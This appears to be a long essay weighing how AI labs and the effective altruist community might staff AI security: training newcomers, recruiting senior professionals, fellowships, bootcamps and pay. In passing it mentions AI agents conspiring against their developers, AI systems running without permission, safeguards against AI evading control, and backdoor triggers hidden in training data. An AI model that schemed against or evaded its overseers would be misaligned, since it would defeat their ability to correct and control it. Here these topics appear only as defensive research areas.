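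Hardware specialists need an employer that designs, builds or operates machines in large numbers, which rules out almost every start-up and non-profit. It also rules out most of the analyst and help-desk jobs that Bloomfield recommended, because they rarely involve firmware. A newcomer with a degree in electronics should probably join a hardware company's firmware team and learn security there. This may be the most useful route, since 80,000 Hours lists hardware among the areas where AI security most needs people.

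Counterintelligence is the hardest of these jobs to learn outside government. A company may suspect a foreign agent once in several years and never find out whether it was right. A state counterintelligence service handles many cases, can compare them with secret information from other sources, and sometimes learns how the other side recruited its agent. It also has legal powers that companies lack.

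Some of the labs' job postings are for people with experience in government or industry. OpenAI's *Industrial Security* posting requires a current Top Secret clearance with access to especially sensitive intelligence, a full polygraph examination, and expert knowledge of the government's rules for classified work. Hardly anybody could meet those requirements without having worked for a government or one of its contractors. For its *Senior Global Security Investigator*, OpenAI wanted at least eight years of investigations, specialist knowledge of geopolitical threats, and a clearance or eligibility for one. For its *Risk Analyst, Corporate Security* role, OpenAI asks for at least six years of managing physical security and counterintelligence risks in "both a corporate and governmental environment", so government service alone would not be enough.

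The labs are more flexible about experience for the parts of the job that don't involve foreign spies. OpenAI's *Open Source Insider Risk Investigator*, who works largely from public information, needs only three years in insider risk, counterintelligence or a related field. Its *Secure Manufacturing and Stealth Investigator* needs eight years, but these can be in corporate or supply chain security. An investigator who has worked only for companies will mostly have dealt with employees who steal for themselves or for a competitor. That experience is useful at a lab, but it gives less practice at recognising someone a foreign service has trained to look ordinary.

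No single employer trains a head of security. The Israeli veteran suggested that effective altruist organisations most need people who can choose sensible policies, hire others who understand security, and tell a chief executive that an attacker could steal all of the company's intellectual property for about $100,000. Someone replied that such people tend to be senior.

A future head of security probably needs to work at a large company to learn good practice, then at a smaller one to take responsibility for everything, and perhaps also in government for a time. In IBM's *How I got started*, an AI security executive named Carignan describes spending about ten years in the intelligence community before moving to a data company. This is only one example, but it suggests how long such a sequence can take.

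### What the years cost

The most obvious drawback is that someone who spends five years protecting Google isn't protecting anything else during that time. If very dangerous AI systems arrive in year three, the training comes too late for its purpose. *AGI safety career advice* gives a similar warning about doctorates and recommends finding a supervisor who would be excited about relevant research. A security trainee could likewise choose work close to AI, such as protecting a cloud company's AI servers, over an equally good job protecting a retailer's payments. The skills would transfer to a lab sooner, and the work might help protect a lab straight away, because labs rent cloud servers.

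People may also stop wanting to move. Newcomers who succeed will have the same options that let senior experts turn down mission-driven organisations. After six years they may have an interesting job, a large mortgage and colleagues who never talk about catastrophic risk. Karnofsky wrote on Cold Takes that being ready to change jobs when a big opportunity appears could be hugely valuable, but that most people would find it very hard late in their careers. He recommended working hard to build the financial, psychological and social ability to do it. That probably means saving much of the salary and keeping friends who still care about the original goal.

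Money should be less of an obstacle than it was in 2019. According to 80,000 Hours, the leading AI companies pay a lot, and even non-profits and small companies in AI security can match the salaries of other security jobs. People who leave government for a lab would normally get a large pay rise. The greater risk is probably that people's interests change, and none of these advisers estimated how often that happens.

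Being able to get a government clearance keeps important options open, as 80,000 Hours says, but clearances also have drawbacks. In the United States, normally only citizens can hold one, so much of an international movement can't follow this route. Holders have to report foreign travel and close foreign contacts. Those who have had access to intelligence secrets must also let the government review what they later write about their work. Holders can't freely share what they know, so a former intelligence officer at a lab may be sure that a supplier is unsafe but be unable to tell uncleared colleagues why.

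Supporters of training elsewhere can reply that years in industry or government do good even if the person never moves to an AI lab. Bloomfield argued that preventing attacks generally makes the world safer, because much of the harm from a break-in falls on people who trusted the company with their information. The work also pays well enough that some people could donate part of their salary. The median for information security analysts in the United States was more than $100,000 in 2021. 80,000 Hours cited an official projection in 2023 that the number of these jobs would grow by 35% between 2021 and 2031, though the forecast predates today's AI agents.

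This is a strong reply for the individual, because protecting a power company is a worthwhile career, but it is less help to an AI lab that was counting on that person and still has to find a senior specialist elsewhere. Chaver also thinks the other places that need defenders are less neglected. She estimates that 150 to 200 people are working on securing critical infrastructure against AI-enabled attacks, and considers that area better supplied with money and talent than the security of AI systems themselves.

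## The case for recruiting people who are already senior

A lab that needs a senior specialist now can hire an experienced security professional and teach them about AI. Supporters of this approach think it is much quicker to teach an expert what is unusual about AI than to turn someone who cares about catastrophic risk into an expert. If they are right, the effective altruist community can look for experts in the existing profession instead of producing them itself. It can persuade some of them that the problem matters and help pay for the months they spend changing jobs.

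### From a comment to the main advice

The idea goes back to the discussion under Zabel and Muehlhauser's 2019 post. The reader who doubted that people could become good at security by planning a career in it suggested getting people "already fairly far in the infosec field" to worry more about global catastrophic risks, but still thought it worthwhile for newcomers to try the career. Open Philanthropy's own failed search for an expert was some evidence against the suggestion.

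In 2023, Jarrah Bloomfield told the Israeli veteran that good heads of security tend to be senior and that the industry doesn't have enough of them. Bloomfield said the problem was especially hard for effective altruists because they "tend to be younger and early to mid-career". The community might therefore have to look outside itself, but other employers will probably be looking for the same people.

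At the time, 80,000 Hours was still appealing mainly to the community's own members. When it published Bloomfield's career review in January 2023, it said it would be "excited to see more altruistically motivated candidates move into this field". In April it told readers they needed "some technical knack" and should expect to enjoy the work, and suggested that anyone poorly suited to it pass the advice on to a friend who might do better.

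By 2026 the main audience was people who already worked in security, and 80,000 Hours gives three reasons for preferring them. They can pick up the AI knowledge they need fairly easily, because it is mostly conceptual and they can teach it to themselves, often after starting the job. Learning to think like an attacker takes time and practice, and the problems are too urgent for AI specialists to spend that time. Most leaders in AI safety have little hands-on security experience, and some don't notice when their ideas overlap with existing security work, so an experienced colleague can save them from reinventing it.

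The login at 2 a.m. shows why the first two reasons are plausible. A responder who comes to a lab from a bank might need a few weeks to learn where the weights are, which researchers use them, and that AI agents may be working all night. A machine learning researcher already knows this but has to learn to guess what an intruder will do after noticing the defenders, and can probably learn that only by handling intrusions. The third reason applies mainly to small research groups.

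According to 80,000 Hours, the field most needs people in infrastructure security, hardware and verification. Verification means checking how others are using their computers, for example to see whether a country is keeping to an agreement on training large models. The field also needs the rare people who have both deep security experience and a real understanding of modern machine learning. 80,000 Hours tells people with these backgrounds that they are "closer to qualified than almost anyone being trained from scratch". It urges experienced professionals to start applying immediately because they may get a job sooner than they expect, but it doesn't say how long such people have typically taken to find one.

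80,000 Hours cites the surplus of junior people to explain why management experience is useful. A senior specialist who manages beginners well gets useful work out of people who would otherwise have no one to guide them. So part of a senior recruit's value depends on having juniors to manage.

### What Chaver found

Abbey Chaver's survey of the field came out a few months before the new 80,000 Hours review. The survey was online by 14 February 2026 and mentions the Trump administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan.

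Chaver listed the main kinds of security work that bear on catastrophic risk, compared the importance of each with the money and attention it was getting, and asked which skills would help most. She estimated how many people worked on each problem by listing organisations and estimating the number of contributors at each. She said that, as a result, she had probably missed independent and unpublished research.

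Five problems were judged important and neglected: protecting model weights and algorithms from theft, controlling who can use a model's dangerous abilities, verifying what large computing clusters are doing, getting useful work out of AI agents that nobody can fully trust, and stopping an AI system that is running without permission.

Besides the mid-career engineers from labs, large cloud companies and national security, Chaver finds a shortage of people who can write technical standards or win over companies and governments. She also wants people who have worked in depth with machine learning systems, especially infrastructure and hardware, which complicates the claim that AI is the easy part to learn. A few weeks of reading will teach a security engineer how a model is trained, but probably not how to run a cluster of tens of thousands of chips, which someone protecting the cluster may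 need to know.

Her finding is also only indirect evidence about the labs' own vacancies. She describes a process in which a policy research organisation such as RAND defines a problem, a technical organisation builds a solution, and companies or regulators adopt it. She thinks too few technical organisations outside the labs build these solutions. Those that exist need people who know how a lab works from the inside, or labs may be unable to use their products. That helps explain why she puts engineers from AI labs on her list. But an engineer who leaves Anthropic to join a start-up creates a senior vacancy at Anthropic. The labs as a group can't solve their shortage by hiring from one another either.

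She asks for mid-career engineers, which is more encouraging for the labs. Engineers with eight years' experience are easier to hire and far more numerous than heads of security at large companies.

Chaver warns that the investigation was shallow and says the opinions in it are her own, not her employer's. Her agreement with 80,000 Hours is weaker evidence than it would be if the two were independent, because her employer has funded 80,000 Hours and both organisations talk to many of the same people in a very small field. She and 80,000 Hours could both be right, but nobody has yet checked by asking the labs how long their senior posts stay open and why candidates refuse them.

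### How the community looks for experts

Chaver and 80,000 Hours send experienced people to Heron AI Security, which advises security professionals on moving into AI security. Heron began with support from Open Philanthropy and also runs a fellowship with Apart Research, an AI safety research group. Heron asks applicants for a sample of work from their main specialty and has them choose among research projects.

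The fellowship lasts four months and takes 8 to 30 hours a week, according to the listing *Heron AI Security Fellowship*. Fellows work remotely in small teams with expert advisers. They need a strong background in security or cryptography, but they don't need experience with AI. They receive $1,000 to $2,000 for each stage they complete. That pay alone is unlikely to attract someone with a six-figure salary, but at eight hours a week they can keep their job. An expert can find out whether the work is interesting before resigning, and the advisers can see how well the expert adapts.

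Anthropic pays much more for its own fellowship, which 80,000 Hours recommends to professionals. For groups starting in May and July 2026, it offered $3,850 a week (about $200,000 a year) and roughly $15,000 a month for computing. More than 80% of earlier fellows produced papers. That is a good result for a research programme, but it doesn't show how many experienced security people took part or later moved to a lab.

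Within a year, the short courses went from teaching beginners in security to seeking experienced professionals. In August 2025, a four-week bootcamp in London taught security to AI safety researchers and engineers. *Apply to the AI Security Bootcamp* described the intended participants as near the start of their journey into security, with a working knowledge of machine learning. The organisers covered all expenses, with support from Open Philanthropy. For the second bootcamp, in Singapore in April 2026, they wanted security professionals with at least five years of hands-on experience and required no background in AI. They planned for only 10 to 12 participants, gave preference to people interested in the risks of the most advanced AI, and chose a week that overlapped with Black Hat Asia, a large security conference. The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board then listed a similar course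 in Las Vegas, run by the training organisation BlueDot Impact, with applications open until 21 June 2026.

The course for security professionals lasts seven days, plus some preparation, while the one for AI researchers lasts four weeks. The difference fits the claim that AI is quicker to learn than security, but it isn't strong evidence. Organisers also have to consider how long people can be away, and a working professional can more easily take a week off than a month. Also, neither course would make anyone an expert in the new subject.

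For people who need longer, Coefficient Giving offers career transition grants. Chaver recommends them to experienced people who think they could contribute but don't yet have a job or project in mind. She also says her organisation would like to fund training in AI risk for security engineers. Under its old name, Open Philanthropy, it had already paid for at least one experiment in developing talent, a $139,228 grant described in *Effective Altruism Israel Information Security Talent Development*.

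Conferences reach people who might never apply for a course. Jeffrey Ladish, Caleb Parikh and a colleague organised the AI Security Forum in Las Vegas in August 2024, the day before DEF CON, one of the best-known hacker conventions. It followed an "X-infosec Forum" the year before. *Consider attending the AI Security Forum '24* lists "mobilising talent to fill the most pressing gaps" among the 2024 event's aims, along with helping people in the field share knowledge and work together.

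For a sceptical professional, the AI Security Forum is probably a better introduction to AI security than an essay about catastrophic risk. The organisers expected about 200 people at the 2025 forum in Las Vegas. The planned speakers included the security chief of Oracle's cloud business and Jason Clinton, Anthropic's chief information security officer, who was to explain how the company had reached a stricter level of security. In one exercise, participants would make decisions on behalf of labs, governments and other states as AI became more powerful.

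Other events follow the same model. Heron helped run the AI Security Forum in Tel Aviv, in partnership with the Israeli conference CyberWeek. A separate meeting in Washington drew about 150 people from AI companies, government agencies and research institutions in 2025, according to the DC AI Security Forum's *Applications Open*, which invited applications for another meeting in June 2026.

These numbers are for places and attendance, and many of the people at the forums already worked on AI security. The fellowship's listing and the course announcements don't give the number of participants who later changed jobs. The programmes could still matter at their present size. If, hypothetically, three of the dozen people on one course moved into the field full-time, they would add 5 to 8% to the 40 to 60 full-time equivalents that Chaver estimates. A tiny course for experts might therefore be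 worth more than a large one for beginners.

Meanwhile, the security profession has begun to retrain its members for AI. ISC2, the non-profit behind CISSP, a widely used qualification for experienced security staff, is developing a certificate in securing AI systems and managing AI-related threats. Axios' *New credential aims to measure AI security skills* (2026) reported in July that ISC2 expected to spend five months deciding what the certificate would cover and who it was for. If many professionals take it, the labs will have more applicants who know something about AI, even if the community does nothing. But banks and insurers will want to hire the same people, and a general certificate may have little to do with defending model weights from a government.

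### Would they come?

Unusual roles and low prestige discouraged experts in 2019, but they are less of an obstacle at the labs today. 80,000 Hours also argues that the security problems are hard enough to keep a world-class engineer interested, which matters to people who could earn a good living anywhere.

Smaller organisations have a harder time recruiting senior people. 80,000 Hours warns that people who join these organisations may build things that nobody uses. Someone who runs a forty-person team at a bank would lose most of their authority by becoming the only security specialist at a research group. A mid-career engineer who is tired of meetings might like the job.

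An expert may also think the whole worry is mistaken. The reader who proposed recruiting established professionals in 2019 said that many people they knew in security thought, for various reasons, that effective altruists were wrong about global catastrophic risks. Many of them had comparable fears of their own, such as that surveillance could let a totalitarian government hold power indefinitely. Such a person might accept that AI is dangerous and still not want to help a few companies keep control of it. Chaver acknowledges a version of this objection, that better security could worsen the concentration of power.

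That report covers one person's acquaintances and is more than seven years old, so it doesn't show how common the disagreement is today. Events since then have probably made the premise easier to accept. In April 2026 Anthropic delayed the release of its Mythos model, which the company said had found vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser. A security professional can find that alarming without having any opinion about superintelligence. But they may conclude that their current employer is about to face much worse attacks, and decide to stay.

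Bloomfield's conversation with the security chief of a large technology company suggests that some experts have never considered the wider harm a leak could cause. When Bloomfield described the damage that could follow if powerful AI leaked from a start-up, the security chief recommended that AI labs buy cyber insurance. Bloomfield objected that insurance wouldn't stop a foreign state from using a stolen language model to brainwash its citizens. The security chief first replied that nobody could sue the lab for that, but then agreed with the point. Bloomfield didn't think the chief was callous, only unused to considering harm beyond the company's own success and survival. The chief had excellent technical judgment and came to understand the reason for protecting the weights within one conversation, but learning to apply it to daily decisions would presumably take longer.

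The amount an expert has to learn also depends on the attacker. In his talk for the 2025 forum in Las Vegas, Joshua Saxe, who led AI security at Meta, argued that securing AI agents is "not fundamentally different from previous technical security challenges". He pointed out that defenders never fully solved malware or ransomware, but combined many partial measures until the risk was acceptable. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, planned to talk about AI agents that conspire against their developers. He thought this problem had "some fundamental structural differences" from the most important security problems of the day and would need new solutions. He noted that agents used in AI research can access secrets, weights and computing power that a developer would be very wary of giving to an unvetted employee.

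The two were discussing somewhat different threats. An experienced responder or hardware engineer already has most of the skill needed to protect weights from human thieves, so the case for recruiting one for that work is strong. Someone who investigates dishonest employees would have more to learn about dishonest software, which has no bank account to examine and can act much faster than a person.

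### Does the move add security or only shift it?

Suppose an AI lab hires a hospital group's only senior security engineer, leaving the group with four juniors. The lab is better protected within weeks. The hospitals then try to hire a replacement, perhaps from an insurer, which in turn recruits from a retailer. Eventually some employer promotes a junior too early or leaves the post empty. That employer may well be the hospital group, since hospitals usually can't match a technology company's pay. Hiring the engineer doesn't increase the world's supply of senior specialists, whereas training a newcomer eventually does.

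Moving the engineer could still be the right decision. If the theft of a very capable model could endanger millions of people, a small reduction in the chance of theft may be worth more than better security at one group of hospitals. That depends on accepting the argument about catastrophic risk, and on the lab using the engineer well. The comparison is closer if the engineer would be leaving a power grid, because a successful attack could kill many people, and AI makes such attacks easier to attempt.

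Chaver's view that critical infrastructure is relatively well supplied gives the recruiters some support. But many of the people she counted work at research organisations and government agencies, so they can't fill in when a rural electricity company loses its only experienced engineer.

The harm a move does elsewhere depends heavily on where the person comes from. A games company can lose a good security engineer without much danger to the public. Engineers at the employers on Chaver's list are harder to spare. The large cloud companies run many of the computers that labs use, so an engineer who moves from one of them to a lab may strengthen the lab's protection of the weights but weaken the cloud company's. Government specialists may already be tracking the groups that want to steal from the labs. Recruiting from games, advertising and retail would do the least damage elsewhere, but fewer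 people there have faced a state-backed attacker.

A senior recruit can also increase the supply of experts by training others. The hospital engineer was presumably doing that already, and the four juniors now have nobody to check their work. If the lab gives the engineer six capable beginners and enough time to teach them, the profession may have more experts after a few years than it would have had otherwise. A lab that hires only experts and keeps them all busy with urgent work will have to take the next one from another employer too.

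## The case for using junior and non-specialist entrants now

Senior specialists are scarce partly because they do work that other people could do. An expert in state-backed attacks may spend the morning getting colleagues to update their laptops. A lab probably needs people with long experience to deal with a state-backed intruder, but the daily work that keeps most intruders out requires much less. Beginners and experienced IT staff could take on that work now.

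Two leaks at Anthropic in March 2026 show why the daily work matters. The company kept draft web pages and other files in a store where everything was public unless somebody marked it private. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic appeared to have forgotten to restrict some of them, which exposed close to 3,000 files, including a draft announcement of its Mythos model. A second Fortune (2026) story reported that, days later, the company accidentally published about 500,000 lines of source code in a release of Claude Code, its programming tool. Anthropic attributed both leaks to human error. A careful web administrator could have made files private by default, and an automatic check of each release might have caught the code. Neither leak involved model weights. Both happened at a company that already had experienced security staff, so they don't show that a beginner would have done better.

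AI has made it more dangerous to neglect basic security. In November, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported a warning from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that attackers using AI can find a forgotten key in minutes. The same key might once have gone unnoticed for years. The agency thought established good practice could prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen. But those attacks were on organisations in many sectors, and a government that wants one lab's model weights can keep trying after the lab has fixed the basics.

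### Which tasks need a senior person

The SFIA Foundation, a non-profit, maintains a framework that sorts IT work into seven levels of responsibility. People at level 1 do routine tasks under close supervision, those at level 4 work autonomously and guide others, and those at level 7 set an organisation's strategy. In a prototype chart, the foundation matched these levels to the jobs in the NICE framework, the US government's standard list of cybersecurity roles. Systems administration starts at level 1, incident response at level 2, insider-threat analysis at level 3 and security architecture at level 4.

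Most of the jobs span several levels. Incident response runs from level 2 to level 5, so asking whether a beginner can "do incident response" is not very useful. In the SFIA Foundation's *Security operations*, a person at level 3 investigates minor breaches by following established procedures, while a person at level 5 makes sure that colleagues investigate breaches promptly and thoroughly. UK Government Security's *Incident management, incident investigation and response* draws a similar line between beginners, who follow written guidelines under supervision, and experts, who advise on the whole organisation's response. Applied to an AI lab or a small research group, the same approach gives roughly this division:

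| Task | What a supervised beginner can do | What needs someone senior |
|---|---|---|
| Device management | Set up laptops, turn on disk encryption, wipe lost machines | Decide which devices may reach model weights |
| Patching | Install routine updates and chase machines that miss them | Decide whether to interrupt a training run for an urgent fix |
| Access control | Close leavers' accounts and list access that nobody uses | Design the rules for copying weights and approve exceptions |
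| Logging | Check that every machine sends its logs | Work out what a careful intruder would leave in them |
| Staff training | Teach colleagues to spot forged emails and use security keys | Brief staff whom a foreign service may try to recruit |
| Alerts | Follow the playbook, save evidence, wake the person on call | Decide when to shut an intruder out |
| State-backed intrusion | Keep a timeline and collect logs on request | Lead the response |

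The beginner's tasks carry risks too. Someone who can install software on every company laptop could install an attacker's software by mistake, or an attacker could steal their password and do it. A senior person should limit what the beginner's account can do, and perhaps require a second person to approve the most powerful actions. Setting those limits takes the senior person far less time than doing the beginner's work.

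Employers already give beginners real security work. In an earlier ISC2 survey covered by Security Magazine, hiring managers named alert monitoring, documentation, scripting, incident response and report writing as the main tasks of entry-level staff. ISC2 surveyed 929 hiring managers in six countries for its *Cybersecurity Hiring Trends Report* (2025), and only 18% thought an entry-level worker could handle cloud security tasks, which is discouraging for labs that keep their models on cloud servers. Even so, 56% of managers said that entry-level staff typically need four to nine months of training to handle tasks independently, according to ISC2's *Organizations Must Amend Early Career Hiring Practices* (2025). The managers were presumably thinking of ordinary company work, and they may have been unusually favourable to beginners because all of them already employed junior staff.

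About a third of the managers also expected entry-level candidates to hold the CISSP qualification, which requires five years of paid experience. Employers who expect this will find few qualified beginners, however many people want the job.

### IT staff and software engineers

Many of the people who determine an organisation's security have no security title. An IT administrator chooses how new laptops are set up, and a software engineer decides whether an internal service checks who is using it. Someone who knows these systems well can build them to be reliable and easy to secure, often better than a security specialist could. Supporters of hiring such people argue that an organisation with an IT team and one security specialist is probably safer than one with a security team and no other technology staff. The security team could find plenty of weaknesses but would have few people able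 to rebuild the affected systems.

If that is right, people building careers in IT operations, cloud infrastructure or software engineering don't have to retrain in security to be useful. A community that steered all its technical members into security could make its organisations less secure, because nobody would be left to build sound systems. IT staff and engineers also do valuable work unrelated to security. Someone who sets up cloud servers for testing AI models, for example, makes the research faster as well as safer.

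The argument is most convincing for small organisations, where one competent administrator may replace a collection of personal laptops and shared passwords. The big labs already employ many excellent engineers, so another one probably adds less to their security. Most employers have to decide whom to hire next rather than choose between an IT team and a security team, and the answer depends on whom they already have.

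In an interview in 80,000 Hours' compilation, Nova DasSarma of Anthropic said some people wrongly assume they aren't qualified to work there because they lack a machine learning background. According to DasSarma, a really strong software engineer "can pick up the ML", which is sometimes fairly easy compared with the software problems, and Anthropic was looking for self-directed people who learned quickly. DasSarma added that infrastructure skills were in great demand, and that applicants for infrastructure jobs faced less competition than applicants for general software jobs.

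This removes one obstacle for engineers, but they still have to learn security. Some have a head start. An engineer who has kept a large online service running has probably been on call, traced a failure through incomplete logs and reversed a bad change at night. This experience prepares them well for much of an incident responder's job, although attackers, unlike server faults, can change their behaviour when they notice an investigation.

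Moving into security from another field is common. In a survey by ISACA (2025), 46% of respondents said more than half of their security staff had come from other fields. ISC2 found that 90% of hiring managers would consider an entry- or junior-level candidate whose only experience was in IT. However, employers seem to be doing less to help people make the move. ISACA reported that the share of organisations training staff from other fields for security roles fell from 41% to 29% in a year.

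### A narrow subfield

People with neither security nor IT experience need another way into the field. 80,000 Hours suggests narrow specialties such as the hardware side of verification and AI control, which develops safeguards meant to work even if an AI system is trying to get around them. It also recommends fellowships such as MATS, Astra and SPAR, academic groups such as Dawn Song's and Florian Tramèr's, and centres such as Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute.

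Chips might help show whether a country was keeping to an agreement. Each chip might send a registry a signed message proving its identity and location, and its packaging might reveal whether anybody had opened or moved it. Other methods would confirm what kind of training a data centre had run. Chaver estimates that 20 to 30 people have contributed to data-centre verification, and only one to five to monitoring labs for AI systems running without permission.

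A beginner is more likely to catch up in such a small field than in incident response. Experienced responders have seen hundreds of break-ins, and much of what they learned is in their heads or in confidential reports. Nobody has comparable experience of catching a country that cheats on an AI treaty, because no such treaty exists. A capable graduate could probably read most of the important public work on verification within a few months and then find an unanswered question. Mistakes in verification research are also easier to correct. Other researchers can criticise a proposed design for months before anyone relies on it, whereas a responder's decision to disconnect a server takes effect at once.

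Ideas in a young field can also spread quickly. Chaver says the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, first publicly promoted a way to verify where chips are. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan later mentioned the idea, and the chipmaker Nvidia developed it as a feature.

But verification is only partly new. It relies on cryptography and chip design, which have plenty of veterans, and it has to withstand governments that want to cheat. An engineer with ten years in chip security could switch to verification and soon overtake a self-taught beginner, so the beginners with the best prospects are probably those with a strong degree in electronics, mathematics or computer science. Chaver thinks that if they choose a problem that turns out to be unsolvable, they can move fairly easily to another on her list, because many of the techniques overlap.

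### Courses and fellowships

The shortest courses teach the basics. The four-week London bootcamp of August 2025 covered cryptography, networks, the security of AI chips and their supply chains, and attacks such as copying a model or hiding a harmful trigger in its training data. According to *Apply to the AI Security Bootcamp*, participants were to spend most of each day programming in pairs. In the last week they would work with a mentor to build a defence, reproduce a significant attack in a controlled setting, or try to break into a system with permission. They needed to know Python, so the course was not for beginners in computing.

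The University of Warwick's *AI Security & Safety* bootcamp ran for eight weeks from July 2026. It was open to all researchers and cost £3,000, with scholarships available. Both courses' announcements predate the courses, so neither includes results.

Fellowships usually last longer and lead to a piece of research. Pivotal offered a fellowship from 9 February to 10 April 2026 for people working on the safety and governance of advanced AI, including those early in their careers. Its alumni have joined Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute, among others. In the previous cohort, 70% of the fellows who applied for extensions received funding to continue for up to six months. Pivotal covers much more than security, so these results are weak evidence of how a security trainee would fare.

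AI security is a young enough field that people can reach leading positions without years in ordinary security jobs. Kristian Rönn, for example, was the mentor for a winter 2026 MATS research stream on the security of AI systems and technical governance. He runs Lucid Computing, which works on hardware verification. His background is in mathematics, philosophy and computer science, and he once worked on global catastrophic risks at Oxford University.

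Anthropic has published the most detailed results, for its four-month fellowship, which doesn't require a doctorate, machine learning experience or published papers. Anthropic says that more than 200 people have taken part since early 2025, that over 65% have published work from the fellowship, and that over 35% of fellows from past cohorts later joined the company full-time. It had earlier advertised that over 80% of fellows produced papers. The lower figure may include recent fellows who haven't finished writing up, or the programme may have become less productive as it grew. Anthropic chooses fellows for their research ability, so many of them would probably have done well without the fellowship.

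### What could go wrong

The most serious danger of having a beginner as an organisation's only security employee is that its leaders will overestimate how secure it is. Suppose a forty-person research group hires a beginner in this role. Six months later, every laptop is encrypted and staff report suspicious emails. The director concludes that the group is secure and lets researchers digitally store sensitive findings they used to keep on paper. The group is now much safer from ordinary criminals, but a state-backed attacker who breaks in through a software supplier can steal more than before.

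A mistaken assurance can also override sensible doubts. In Bloomfield's account of the Podesta theft, the victim was already suspicious of the forged email when the campaign's IT team vouched for it.

In the 80,000 Hours compilation, Robert Wiblin asked Holden Karnofsky whether better security might give AI companies "false comfort" if governments could still steal their models. Karnofsky replied that if many great security people were warning that a system wasn't safe, everyone would probably feel less secure than they do now. That depends on having people who can recognise the danger and convince leaders of it, and a beginner may not be able to do either. A small group can reduce the problem by having the beginner write down which attackers its defences are not meant to stop, and by paying an experienced outsider to review the list once or twice a year, since it is much easier to hire an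 expert for a few days than for a permanent job.

Beginners also need someone to check their work, but that person doesn't always have to be a scarce security specialist. An experienced IT manager can check whether a beginner has patched the laptops and closed the right accounts. Organisations should start beginners on tasks that most people in IT can check, and save specialists' time for reviewing unusual alerts and access to model weights.

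Research fellowships are limited in a different way, because writing a good paper on chip security doesn't prepare someone to lead the response to a break-in. Anthropic says its former fellows joined the company to work on AI safety, but it doesn't say how many joined the teams that protect its systems. The security projects it highlights include AI agents that found vulnerabilities worth $4.6 million in blockchain contracts, and a method for quickly blocking new ways around a model's safeguards. The second became a key part of Anthropic's protections against misuse, but neither project fills a vacancy for an incident responder. Research can still reduce the need for senior staff in the long run. For instance, if a new tool could reliably prove what firmware a server is running, a less experienced engineer could clear most deliveries and call the hardware specialist only when something didn't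 match.

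## Does commitment to the mission add something that pay cannot buy?

A community has little reason to train its own security specialists if well-paid, well-briefed professionals would do the job equally well. Bloomfield thought they often wouldn't, because the industry's standard advice is meant for companies that want to make money and satisfy regulators. Bloomfield argued that someone who understands a high-impact organisation's goals could therefore be far more useful there than another candidate. One reader found this claim surprising and pointed out that much of the case for the career depended on it.

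### The contractors and the lost sale

The reader asked whether organisations had actually reported this problem, and why they couldn't simply explain their unusual needs to the people they hired. Bloomfield described a company with altruistic goals that feared a break-in could stop it from achieving them. It hired contractors, who recommended working on security policies. Companies often use such policies to reassure business customers, and the contractors wrote these for that purpose, although the company wanted better security for other reasons. They wrote that staff should follow the rules for the good of the company and not be the reason it "loses a sale", even though the company had clearly explained its motives and culture. Bloomfield had some sympathy for the contractors, since many companies pretend to care about their mission more than money and few really do.

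Bloomfield's other example, the security chief who recommended insurance, partly supports the reader, because one counterargument was enough to change the chief's mind. The contractors are better evidence for Bloomfield, since they had a clear explanation and still missed the point. But contractors can easily reuse what they wrote for the last client and leave before anyone complains, and a permanent employee with the same background might have learned. Bloomfield also didn't say that the policies left the company easier to attack, and a policy that annoys everyone who reads it can still get laptops encrypted.

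Neither story includes a committed specialist who did better. Together they show that one briefing may not be enough, and that a client who knows little about security can pay for the wrong work. Bloomfield recalled hearing of similar trouble with outsourced accounting, which suggests that the problem isn't limited to security.

Bloomfield also thought contractors could work well on technical tasks that need expertise but little judgment about the mission. Anthropic's programme for finding weaknesses in its systems is an example. According to 虎嗅网's *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026), a Chinese article on the labs' search for people to catch insiders, the security company Cathedral took part by attacking the outside software that Anthropic used for personnel, customer records and IT. Within 12 hours, Cathedral's AI agent had reached meeting notes, salaries and messages about Anthropic's most advanced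 models. Anthropic said the test affected only a limited set of systems and never reached model weights or code. Anthropic didn't need to know what Cathedral's founders thought about catastrophic risk, because it could check whether the weaknesses were real.

The reader replied that if the problem is that experts don't understand the mission, a consultancy might solve it. A few people could advise organisations on managing contractors and help brief them, without doing the security work themselves. Relatively few people would then need to build a career in the field. The reader compared this to mental health, which matters a great deal to people trying to do good but doesn't give many of them a reason to retrain as psychiatrists.

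Another commenter would have solved the problem for one or two organisations before trying to serve ten. This commenter also wanted someone inside each organisation to be personally responsible for security, able to make decisions, and knowledgeable enough to judge other people's advice. Consultants usually don't carry that responsibility, though they could help an organisation hire someone who would. The editor of Bloomfield's review thought a head of security made sense in many cases, depending on an organisation's size and needs.

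### Choosing the threats

People who praise commitment may have several qualities in mind. A committed specialist might defend against different threats, accept a job that others find odd, keep pressing for security when it costs money, or be safer to trust with secrets. An employer can find substitutes for some of these qualities more easily than for others.

The contractors and the security chief both misjudged what they were supposed to protect. Bloomfield noted that many companies and security professionals explicitly don't try to stop states, and ignore harm to outsiders. At the big labs, a briefing can now correct much of this. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) describes the filing Anthropic made before its shares were listed in November, in which it told investors that it expected people to apply for jobs under false identities, and that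 state-backed groups and competitors might put pressure on existing staff. A security engineer who has never thought about catastrophic risk can learn from this public filing that spies are interested in the company. Anthropic would also lose a great deal of money if somebody stole its best model, so it has an ordinary commercial reason to guard against the same threat.

Commercial caution works less well for a model the lab has retired. The lab no longer earns anything from it, but a thief could still strip out its safeguards and use it to hurt people. A specialist who ranks systems by commercial value might protect the old weights poorly. The lab can prevent this by ranking systems by the harm a thief could do with them. Someone who understands the mission well has to think of making this ranking, but most of the security team only needs to be competent enough to follow it.

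### Can the labs hire the best people?

An unusual job like the one Open Philanthropy struggled to fill in 2018 is generally easier to fill at a higher salary. In 2023 Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that AI companies might one day hire all the best people in security and make security a priority, but that they were "not even close" to doing so.

AI labs now offer high salaries. Recent advertisements, including OpenAI's *Security Engineer, Agent Security* and *Security Engineer, Infrastructure Security*, list the following base pay, plus shares in the company.

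| Job | Lab | Base salary |
|---|---|---|
| Senior software security engineer | Anthropic | $320,000–$405,000 |
| Incident responder | Anthropic | $300,000–$405,000 |
| Infrastructure security engineer (San Francisco, Seattle or New York) | OpenAI | $325,000–$405,000 |
| Agent security engineer | OpenAI | $266,000–$445,000 |
| Insider-threat engineer | OpenAI | $266,000–$385,000 |

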